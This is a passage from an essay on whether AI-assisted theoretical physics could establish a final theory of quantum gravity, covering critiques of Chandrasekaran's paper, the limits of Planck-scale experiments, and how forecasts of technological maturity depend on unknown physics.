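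Physicists usually treat gravity as small ripples on a fixed background of space and time, but this approach fails near the Planck energy. Chandrasekaran starts instead from a causal diamond, the region containing every place and time that a signal could pass through on its way from one event to a later one. If the two events happen a year apart in the same place, the diamond is a ball that grows to half a light-year in radius and then shrinks. Light rays form its boundary. The gravitational data on those rays determine the field inside, so Chandrasekaran applies quantum theory to the data and doesn't have to choose a background.

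The paper's main claims are:

- Calculations give finite answers. For the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the usual expansion in powers of Newton's constant gives infinity, but Chandrasekaran's method does not.
- A large diamond with a given maximum size has a finite number of independent quantum states, so its area can take only certain values.
- The entropy of a black hole is A/4 in units of the Planck length squared, where A is its surface area. This is the standard formula, and a small correction to it also matches one that Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method.
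- Einstein's equations emerge at low energies, together with their first quantum corrections.

An expansion can give infinity when the exact answer is finite. The integral of 1/(x + g) from x = 0 to x = 1 is ln((1 + g)/g), or about 4.6 when g is 0.01. If we expand in powers of g before integrating, the leading term is the integral of 1/x, which is infinite. Chandrasekaran claims that gravity behaves similarly, with Newton's constant in the role of g.

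Others had taken similar approaches. In July 2026 Ciambelli and Klinger, in *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces*, also applied quantum theory to data on two intersecting surfaces made of light rays. Even if Chandrasekaran's theory is right, it would not be a final theory, because it leaves out matter and every force except gravity.

### Oppenheim's three checks

Within days, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim replied in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that the paper does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He proposed three checks for any candidate theory.

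The first is whether it derives the entropy of a black hole by counting arrangements. The entropy of a gas reflects the number of ways to arrange its molecules without changing how it looks from outside. A black hole with the Sun's mass has an entropy of about 10^77, so a quantum theory of gravity should find about e^(10^77) hidden arrangements. String theorists have counted them for some special black holes. Oppenheim objects that Chandrasekaran reaches the formula by an older mathematical route, without counting arrangements. Chandrasekaran's result also depends on the claim that a diamond has finitely many states, and Oppenheim says the proof is circular.

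The second check is diffeomorphism invariance, the symmetry of general relativity. Physical results cannot depend on how we label points in space and time, just as the distance between two towns cannot depend on the grid printed on the map. Oppenheim says that Chandrasekaran assumes this symmetry as an axiom and never shows that any theory satisfies the axioms. But Chandrasekaran claims to show in an appendix that a version of general relativity satisfies one set of axioms for quantum gravity. So part of the disagreement is about whether a proof works, which other physicists can check line by line.

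The third question is whether the theory reduces to general relativity when quantum effects are small. Chandrasekaran claims it does. Oppenheim replies that the argument relies on a Hamiltonian that the paper never constructs. A Hamiltonian is the operator that determines how a quantum system changes over time.

Oppenheim also objects to starting with a classical theory and turning it into a quantum one. In quantum mechanics, position times momentum differs from momentum times position, so one classical formula can lead to several quantum theories. Chandrasekaran simplifies Einstein's equations before applying quantum theory, and reversing those steps might give a different result. Oppenheim has a stake here because he promotes a rival theory, described in *Postquantum gravity* (2026), in which gravity is never quantum. But his three checks don't depend on that theory, and most researchers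 in the field would probably accept them.

Oppenheim also had Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and compare them with the paper. They listed 21 and concluded that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, avoids six by assumption and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not check every detail. The physics blog atdotde, in *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), relied largely on discussing the paper with Claude and likewise concluded that important issues remain. Agents checked their own work leniently in Lee and colleagues' test, so AI reviews like these are better for finding possible errors than for settling whether they are real. Oppenheim's specific objections still look serious enough that nobody should regard quantum gravity as solved.

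### What a computer can check

Mathematicians have a better way to settle such arguments. They can write a proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and have a computer check every step. Oppenheim points out that physics has nothing like it and expects more false alarms as a result.

A checked proof can establish what a theory's equations imply, but only observation can show where they stop describing nature. The Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use for flowing air and water, are an example. For more than a century nobody knew whether a smooth flow obeying them always stays smooth. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution with a formal proof, which Chandra and colleagues cite, showing that such a flow can break down in a finite time, with speeds that grow without limit. Real water cannot do this, because it is made of molecules and nothing in it can travel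 faster than light.

In November, OpenAI announced a proposed definition of the Standard Model on a grid of points. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra led the proof behind it. Physicists have used grids for the strong force for decades, but the weak force is much harder to put on a grid because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. An exact definition would make the known theory's mathematics more secure, but it wouldn't show that nature follows the theory at higher energies.

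A superintelligent theorist could therefore remove almost all doubt about what a theory implies. It could state the theory's axioms precisely and prove that they are consistent with general relativity at low energies, or that they give the right black-hole entropy. These proofs would still not show that the axioms are true.

### An accelerator for the Planck energy

The direct way to test a theory of quantum gravity would be to collide particles at the Planck energy, about 10^15 times the energy of collisions in the Large Hadron Collider. A larger ring would not work, because charged particles lose energy as radiation when they turn. A proton's loss per lap is proportional to E⁴/R, where E is its energy and R is the radius of the ring. To avoid losing all its energy in a single lap, a proton with half the Planck energy would need a ring trillions of times wider than the observable universe.

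A straight accelerator avoids this loss, but modern designs give a particle only about 3 × 10^7 eV per metre, so the two arms together would be about 40,000 light-years long. Stronger fields would shorten the accelerator, but fields above about 5 × 10^11 volts per metre, the strength that holds an electron in a hydrogen atom, would tear ordinary materials apart. An accelerator whose walls had to withstand its own fields would therefore be at least two or three light-years long.

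In the 1990s the physicists Aharon Casher and Shmuel Nussinov argued that no accelerator could reach the Planck energy. They examined several designs, some using electric and magnetic fields and others using gravity, and found that each would fail in a universe of finite age and size. They suggested that this might not be a coincidence, since energies above the Planck energy may have no physical meaning for a single particle. But they could rule out only the designs on their list, and the history of superconductors shows how unreliable such lists can be.

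In 2015 the astronomer Brian Lacki asked how much energy such an accelerator would need if a civilization somehow managed to build one. Two particles would probably have to pass within about a Planck length of each other to reveal new physics, which makes the target about 10^-69 square metres in area. Protons collide in ordinary ways over an area of at least 10^-29 square metres, so only about one collision in 10^40 would be useful. Each collision takes at least the Planck energy, or 2 × 10^9 joules. A single useful one would therefore require 2 × 10^49 joules, which is what about 100 Suns would release if their mass were converted entirely to energy. Lacki suggested looking for the extremely energetic neutrinos that the machine would give off.

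Small black holes might provide a way to reach the Planck scale using less energy. According to Hawking's calculation, a black hole gets hotter as it evaporates, and the last few particles it emits should have energies near the Planck energy. A black hole of 1,000 tonnes contains only about 10^23 joules. But to make one, a civilization would have to squeeze that mass into a region about a million times smaller than a proton. Each black hole would also emit only a few useful particles among many less energetic ones. Experiments at the Planck scale may therefore be possible in principle, but nobody knows how to do them.

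### Indirect tests

Some effects of very high energies may be detectable without an accelerator. For example, a tiny difference in speed between photons of different energies adds up over a long journey, so observations of light from a distant gamma-ray burst have tested one possible effect of quantum gravity beyond the Planck energy. Such tests work only for theories that predict an effect large enough to detect in this way, and many do not.

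Proton decay would be evidence about particles far too heavy to make. In simple unified theories, a proton's lifetime grows as the fourth power of the mass of the particle that causes the decay. The present lower limit on the lifetime, about 2 × 10^34 years, implies a mass of at least several times 10^15 GeV. If the particle had the Planck mass, the lifetime would be around 10^48 years, and seeing one decay a year would take about as much water as the Earth's oceans hold. Neutrinos passing through the water would also produce events that look like decays. Searches for proton decay can therefore test unified theories well below the Planck energy, but are unlikely to reach it.

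The early universe reached higher energies than any machine has. If inflation occurred, it would have stretched quantum fluctuations of gravity into waves that left a faint swirling pattern in the cosmic microwave background. Telescopes at the South Pole have not found this pattern, so any inflation must have happened at energies below about 1.5 × 10^16 GeV, roughly a thousandth of the Planck energy. The power of the waves falls as the fourth power of the energy of inflation, so at a tenth of that energy limit the signal would be 10,000 times weaker and might never be visible. Cosmologists also have only one universe to observe, and greater intelligence will not let them rerun its beginning or observe another.

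Tabletop experiments could answer a more basic question, whether gravity is quantum at all. In 2017 two groups proposed putting each of two tiny diamonds into a quantum combination of two positions. The gravity between the diamonds depends on how far apart they are, so each pair of positions would shift the quantum state by a different angle, roughly

φ = Gm²t / ħd

where m is the mass of each diamond, d the distance between them and t the duration of the experiment. For diamonds of 10^-14 kilograms held 0.2 millimetres apart for 2.5 seconds, the angle is about an eighth of a full turn. That is enough to entangle the diamonds noticeably, and on most physicists' assumptions a classical field could not do this. The experiment is still very hard. The heaviest objects that physicists had put into such combinations by 2025 were clusters of a few thousand atoms, tens of millions of times lighter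 than the diamonds.

A positive result would count against Oppenheim's theory, but it would not identify the right quantum theory of gravity, because string theory and its quantum rivals all predict entanglement here. So does general relativity treated as an effective field theory.

AI could make these indirect tests much more useful by working out what each candidate theory predicts for thousands of possible experiments, including ones no person would think of. This may be the most helpful thing a superintelligent science could do for testing.

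### Could reasoning alone pick out one theory?

If experiments can't decide between theories, perhaps only one of them makes sense. The derivation of string amplitudes from a few general assumptions is a step toward showing this, and a superintelligent theorist could go much further. Such a theorist could also strengthen Dawid's argument from the lack of rivals by searching for them more thoroughly. In the earlier example, a search that had a 90% chance of finding any rival, but found none, made string theory 92% likely. If the search had a 99.9% chance, the same result would make string theory 99.9% likely.

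But nobody could be sure how good the search had been. Testing the searcher on a problem from history would give some idea. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested training an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. Repeated successes would be good evidence that the system can think of theories that people miss, but weaker evidence that it could think of the final theory, which might be much harder to imagine than any theory so far.

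The search also depends on the requirements every candidate must meet. Physicists learned the main ones, relativity and quantum mechanics, from experiments, not logic. If one of the requirements has a 20% chance of being false, even a perfect search cannot make the surviving theory more than 80% likely. Reasoning can show that only one theory satisfies certain principles, but it cannot show that nature satisfies them at energies nobody has tested.

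Simplicity will not show with certainty that a theory is final either. Suppose we call a theory final if it is the shortest computer program that reproduces every observation. By Chaitin's theorem, a fixed set of axioms cannot prove that a program is the shortest for its task if the program exceeds a certain length. A very short final theory might be short enough to avoid this limit. If the theory is longer, even a superintelligence might never be able to prove that no simpler one exists.

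### How confident could anyone be?

A superintelligent science could still have very good reasons to believe its theory. Suppose the theory had no adjustable numbers and correctly predicted all 26 constants of the extended Standard Model to three digits each. The chance of doing that by luck would be about one in 10^78. If the theory also met Crowther's conditions for a fundamental theory, there would be little reason to expect deeper physics. String theory's landscape suggests that the true theory may not make such predictions, in which case this evidence would never be available.

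Even perfect agreement with experiment would be stronger evidence that the theory is accurate than that it is final. Quantum electrodynamics predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism correctly to about one part in 10^12, yet it is only a limiting case of the electroweak theory. The superintelligence's theory could likewise be a limiting case of a deeper theory that differs from it only at energies no machine can reach.

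This remaining doubt would be harmless for most technology, because two theories that predict the same results for everything a machine can do also set the same limits on it. Vacuum decay is an exception because it could depend on particles too heavy for anyone to make. Two theories could therefore predict the same result for every possible experiment but different lifetimes for empty space.

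## What do forecasts of technological maturity assume about physics?

People who forecast what a mature civilization could do usually assume that continued research will eventually let it do nearly everything the laws of physics allow. They also assume that today's physics is a good guide to what those laws allow. New physics could disprove the second assumption without disproving the first.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

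In his technological completion conjecture, Bostrom proposes that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture gives no date and doesn't predict how people will use these capabilities, so a civilization able to build planet-sized computers might never build one.

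EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, leaves out the words "important" and "basic" and refers to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. That version is much harder to defend, because the laws presumably allow some useless machines that nobody may ever bother to develop.

Bostrom's main reason for the conjecture is that research spills over from one area to another. He compares the possible capabilities to the space inside a large but finite box, and research to sand. Where people pour the sand determines which corners fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. Researchers may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For example, an international project took 13 years to read the first human genome, but one laboratory can now read a genome in about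 a day.

Bostrom also considers what could stop technology from improving. A long series of hard steps would only delay a civilization if each step was feasible. A technology would stay out of reach for good only if it were something like a machine so complex and so intolerant of errors that nobody could build it by trial and error or test its parts separately. Such barriers would have to block every route to advanced technology, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, and he thinks that unlikely. A civilization could also decide to stop doing research. That would not refute the conjecture, which applies only if research continues, but the decision would have to be worldwide and permanent.

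These are good reasons to expect a civilization to obtain most important capabilities. But the conjecture covers all of them, so a single exception would refute it. Bostrom accepts that a possible technology might be too hard to develop however long people tried, or that people might never develop it. The comparison with sand also assumes an unlimited supply. If dark energy stays constant, a civilization can collect only a finite amount of matter and energy, so its research may end before it has obtained every important capability. Since nobody has defined "important" and "basic" exactly, a defender could dismiss almost any exception as unimportant. The conjecture therefore works better as a rule of thumb than as a strict claim.

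New physics would not be an exception to the conjecture, because what is possible depends on the actual laws, whether or not anyone knows them. Someone in 1890 could have accepted the conjecture and also believed that no fuel could ever be much better than coal. The discovery of nuclear energy would have refuted the belief about fuel but not the conjecture.

Specific forecasts are more vulnerable to errors and gaps in known physics. Many rely on what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses computer simulation and established physical laws to study machines that nobody can build yet. Bostrom calls this arguably the best method available. But its results can be wrong if those laws fail under the conditions in which a machine would work, and the method leaves out machines that depend on undiscovered laws.

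### Whatever the laws do not forbid

The physicist David Deutsch, who proposed the rule for time loops, makes a related claim about what people could do, whether or not they ever do it. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he wrote that any physical change "not forbidden by laws of nature is achievable, given the right knowledge" (quoted in Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*). He calls this a "momentous dichotomy" because it means every physical change is either forbidden or achievable.

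*Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) defines a task as a change from one physical state to another, such as turning hydrogen and nitrogen into ammonia. A constructor is anything that can cause such a change and remain able to cause it again, such as a catalyst or a factory. A task is possible if the laws of physics set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it or how well the constructor could keep its ability to do so.

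People may never perform some possible task, either by accident or because they lack the knowledge or wealth. But if some obstacle had to remain whatever anyone knew, that fact would itself be a law of nature, and the task would have been impossible all along.

The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on how Deutsch defines a law. Fallible Pieces raises the worry that the argument is a tautology, since we can obviously solve a problem if we know how to solve it. Deutsch's view gets its substance from his further claim that there are no barriers to knowledge. He argues that anything unknowable would affect the things we do know about, so we could not understand those either. Effective field theories are a strong counterexample, because they work at low energies whatever the laws at high energies are.

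Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* raises much the same objection to Deutsch that Dyson raised to Weinberg. It prefers the astrophysicist Martin Rees's view that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Again, the objection is weaker if machines can do the understanding.

### Resources, starting conditions and search

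Deutsch's dichotomy allows for limits on resources, because he includes the resources in the description of the task. One of his examples is to turn a mass m of hydrogen into a mass M of gold using energy of at most E. Relativity forbids this if E is less than (M − m)c². Making two kilograms of gold from one kilogram of hydrogen therefore takes at least 9 × 10^16 joules. Any known method would take about twice as much, because it would also create an antiparticle for each new proton or neutron, and these would be discarded. Whether a task is achievable depends on the resources allowed, and new physics could change the amount required. For instance, a practical way to change baryon number might make the antiparticles unnecessary.

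Starting conditions are harder to account for, because the laws might allow a machine to keep working if one already existed but provide no way to build it from anything found in nature. Deutsch counts the machine's task as impossible in that case. He calls a task "pharaonic" if it includes collecting everything needed to begin, after the biblical pharaoh who made his slaves find their own materials for bricks. Whether people can perform a pharaonic task may depend on where and when they live. For example, if magnetic monopoles formed only in the early universe, a civilization with none within reach could not build a machine that uses them unless it could recreate those conditions.

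Deutsch hopes that the right principles will also determine how the universe began, so that they alone would settle what anyone can build. Nobody has shown this, so two civilizations under the same laws could still have different technological limits because they started with different things.

Search is the hardest limit to get around, because Deutsch's claim provides no method for finding the right knowledge. A design with 1,000 yes-or-no choices has about 10^301 versions. If a civilization turned all the matter it could ever reach into computers and ran them at the known limit on computing speed for 10^100 years, they would complete only about 10^210 steps. The best version might therefore never be found, even if no physical law rules it out.

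Engineers seldom need the best version, though. Wolfram has searched large numbers of very simple programs for ones that do a useful job, such as generating a hash code (a short fingerprint of a file). He reports that such searches often succeed, even if nobody can easily understand how the program works. That is encouraging for capabilities that many designs would provide. But if only one design in 10^301 provides a capability, Deutsch's dichotomy could be true and Bostrom's conjecture false, because the right knowledge would be enough to achieve the capability but nobody would ever get that knowledge.

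### Would hidden potential run out too?

Magnus Vinding's *What might we infer about optimized futures?* discusses futures in which technology has reached its limits in areas such as computing, materials and speed of travel. Vinding considers the objection that much more progress may be possible, far beyond what current physics seems to allow. He replies that people would presumably discover this potential eventually and then exhaust it too. Technology would still reach limits, but they would be more extreme than we now think and it would reach them later.

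Vinding estimates that computing could reach its known limits within about 250 years if it keeps improving at its current rate. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A kilogram of today's chips performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and the known limit is 5.4 × 10^50. Reaching it would take about 119 doublings, or 240 years at one doubling every two years. If undiscovered physics made the limit a million times higher, the same growth would reach it in another 40 years. There is no guarantee that growth will stay that steady, but even a much higher limit need not delay maturity for long.

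Vinding's reply is convincing for any fixed amount of hidden potential, but it does not cover an endless series of discoveries that each raise the limit. He thinks the claim that technology has no limits is stronger and has less evidence than the claim that it has some. This seems right, since physicists have tested the speed of light and energy conservation very precisely and nobody has seen a technology improve without end.

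The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler took the opposite view in *Tipler's Law of Unlimited Progress* (2004), written when the website Edge asked scientists to propose a law. He wrote that "the laws of physics place no limits on progress" and even require the knowledge and wealth of intelligent beings to become infinite by the end of time. He gave no argument there, but he had published one in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). That argument works only if the universe stops expanding and then collapses. Intelligent life would draw energy from the uneven collapse and think faster and faster, completing infinitely many thoughts before the end.

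The universe's accelerating expansion makes a collapse look unlikely, though changing dark energy could still allow one. The thoughts would also have to become shorter than the Planck time, a scale at which physics is untested. Tipler's law is therefore speculation about unsettled physics. Even if he is right, some limits would remain, because a civilization with infinite knowledge could still be unable to travel faster than light.

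### Could a civilization tell that it had reached a ceiling?

The answer depends partly on whether there is a final theory and whether anyone knows it.

| | Is there a ceiling? | Could a civilization tell that it had reached it? | Would stagnation be evidence of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final theory is known | Yes, wherever the theory implies one | Yes, if the limit follows easily from the laws; perhaps not, if it depends on the best design | Only useful where nobody can calculate the limit |
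| A final theory exists but is unknown | Yes, wherever the theory implies one | No, only that it had reached the limit set by the known laws | Some, if people have searched thoroughly |
| There is no final theory | For some capabilities, perhaps | No | Weak, because the next discovery may just be hard to reach |

A final theory need not limit everything. If Newton's laws had been final, there would be no top speed. Limits can also exist without a final theory, and improvement can continue forever below them, as the numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on keep increasing but never reach 1. In Cao and Schweber's endless tower of theories, each new theory might allow a slightly better engine, but if energy conservation held at every level, no engine could ever put out more energy than it took in. If Cartwright is right that laws form a patchwork, a limit might hold in some conditions and fail in others.

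Even if the levels of physics never end, there could be a practical limit to how many can be explored. Each new level might take more energy to explore than the last, until the next one needed more than any civilization could collect. Technology that depended on exploring that level would then be permanently out of reach. By Deutsch's reasoning, this limit would itself be a law of nature, even though no theory of physics was final.

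People have mistaken a lack of progress for a physical limit before. The record temperature for superconductors had stayed at 23 kelvin for 13 years when copper ceramics exceeded the supposed limit.

As with the search for rivals to string theory, failing to find an improvement is stronger evidence that none exists when the search was more likely to find one. Suppose a civilization thinks there is a 50% chance that it has reached a technological ceiling, and then makes no progress for 1,000 years. If thorough research had an 80% chance of finding any improvement that existed, the probability of a ceiling rises to 83%. If the research had only a 10% chance, because the problem was very hard or few people worked on it, the probability rises to 53%.

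The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is poor evidence about what physics allows, because astronomers would see the same thing if civilizations were extremely rare. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) explains the silence by assuming that our galaxy contains a modest number of civilizations that have all stopped at about the same technological level. They may be much more advanced than we are, but they have made no leap comparable to harnessing electricity and use no laws unknown to us. The paper sets aside the idea that we are alone in the galaxy, because that would make us extraordinary. Its explanation may be right, but the low limit on technology is one of its assumptions.

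### Why lower limits are firmer than upper ones

A forecaster can avoid much of this uncertainty by estimating the minimum a mature civilization could do. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) argued that nobody can be confident of an upper limit on future computing without a "theory of everything", because unknown physical phenomena might get around the limits implied by current theories. He thought lower limits were much safer because estimating them requires only mechanisms that people already understand.

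Drexler has outlined a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, that would carry out 10^21 instructions a second. Bostrom cites this design and an estimate of 10^42 operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. He estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. The planet-sized computer could do that in one second with at most a millionth of its power, so his argument works even if the true ceiling is far higher. It may well be, since the known speed limit for a computer with Jupiter's mass is about 10^78 operations a second, 10^36 times the estimate he used.

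One design that would work is enough to establish a lower limit. If physicists have tested the relevant laws under the conditions the design needs, later discoveries may lead to better designs but will not stop this one from working. An upper limit has to hold for every design, including those that depend on undiscovered laws. Deutsch describes a similar difference in how we learn what is possible. Known laws can rule out a task, but on the usual approach to physics, nobody can show that a task is possible without designing a constructor for it.

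Lower limits on what technology could achieve are also uncertain. A design can work on paper and fail in practice, and Bostrom noted in 2007 that there was no consensus on whether the kind of molecular manufacturing Drexler proposed was feasible. A large quantum computer might not work if quantum mechanics is only approximate, and no design would work if the vacuum decayed.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom described a mature stage as one with most of the capabilities that people can currently show to be consistent with physical laws. That standard depends on the laws known today. If maturity were defined by the actual laws, it could require much more, and a civilization with every capability we can now show to be possible could still be far from reaching it.

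### Planning for a ceiling that might be a million times higher

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 99% chance that the ceiling on some capability is where the known laws put it, and a 1% chance that it is a million times higher. If we call the known ceiling 1, the mean is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,000

The median is still 1. A small chance of new physics has raised the expected ceiling ten-thousandfold without changing the most likely one.

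An engineer should usually plan for the median, because a machine that needs the higher ceiling would fail 99 times in 100. The mean matters more for deciding how much to spend on looking for new physics, because one success could make up for many failures. But considering only the mean leads to extreme choices. If value is proportional to capability, raising the chance of the higher ceiling from 1% to 1.01% adds 100 to the mean, so a civilization that cared only about the mean would give up everything the known laws allow for that small increase in probability.

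There are good reasons not to go that far. Nobody can tell a 1% chance of such physics from a 0.01% chance, yet the mean falls from about 10,000 to about 101 if the lower figure is right, while the median stays the same. The mean may also be infinite. If each tenfold increase in the ceiling is a tenth as likely as the one before, every step adds the same amount to the mean, and the total grows without limit. Each further gain in capability may also be worth less than the last. If each tenfold increase is equally valuable, the gamble in the example is worth only as much as a guaranteed 15% increase in the ceiling.

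The numbers also depend on which capability is being forecast. Converting fuel completely to energy would release about 140 times as much as hydrogen fusion, so a 1% chance of achieving it raises the mean only from 1 to 2.4 times fusion's yield. The mean is most misleading for computing, where a small change to quantum mechanics might make an enormous difference. Higher limits are also not always better, since the same physics might let someone destroy everything.

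A sensible compromise is to design machines around the median and treat the mean as a reason to keep options open where that sacrifices little. Even a million-year delay would put only a tiny share of the reachable galaxies out of reach, so a civilization that survived the wait could study physics for a very long time before committing its resources irreversibly.

Vinding suggests prioritizing values and institutions over faster technological progress, because many different civilizations would end up with much the same technology but might use it very differently. This advice doesn't depend on how high the limits of technology are, but it assumes that technology will approach them whatever we do now, which is close to assuming that Bostrom's conjecture and its condition are both true.
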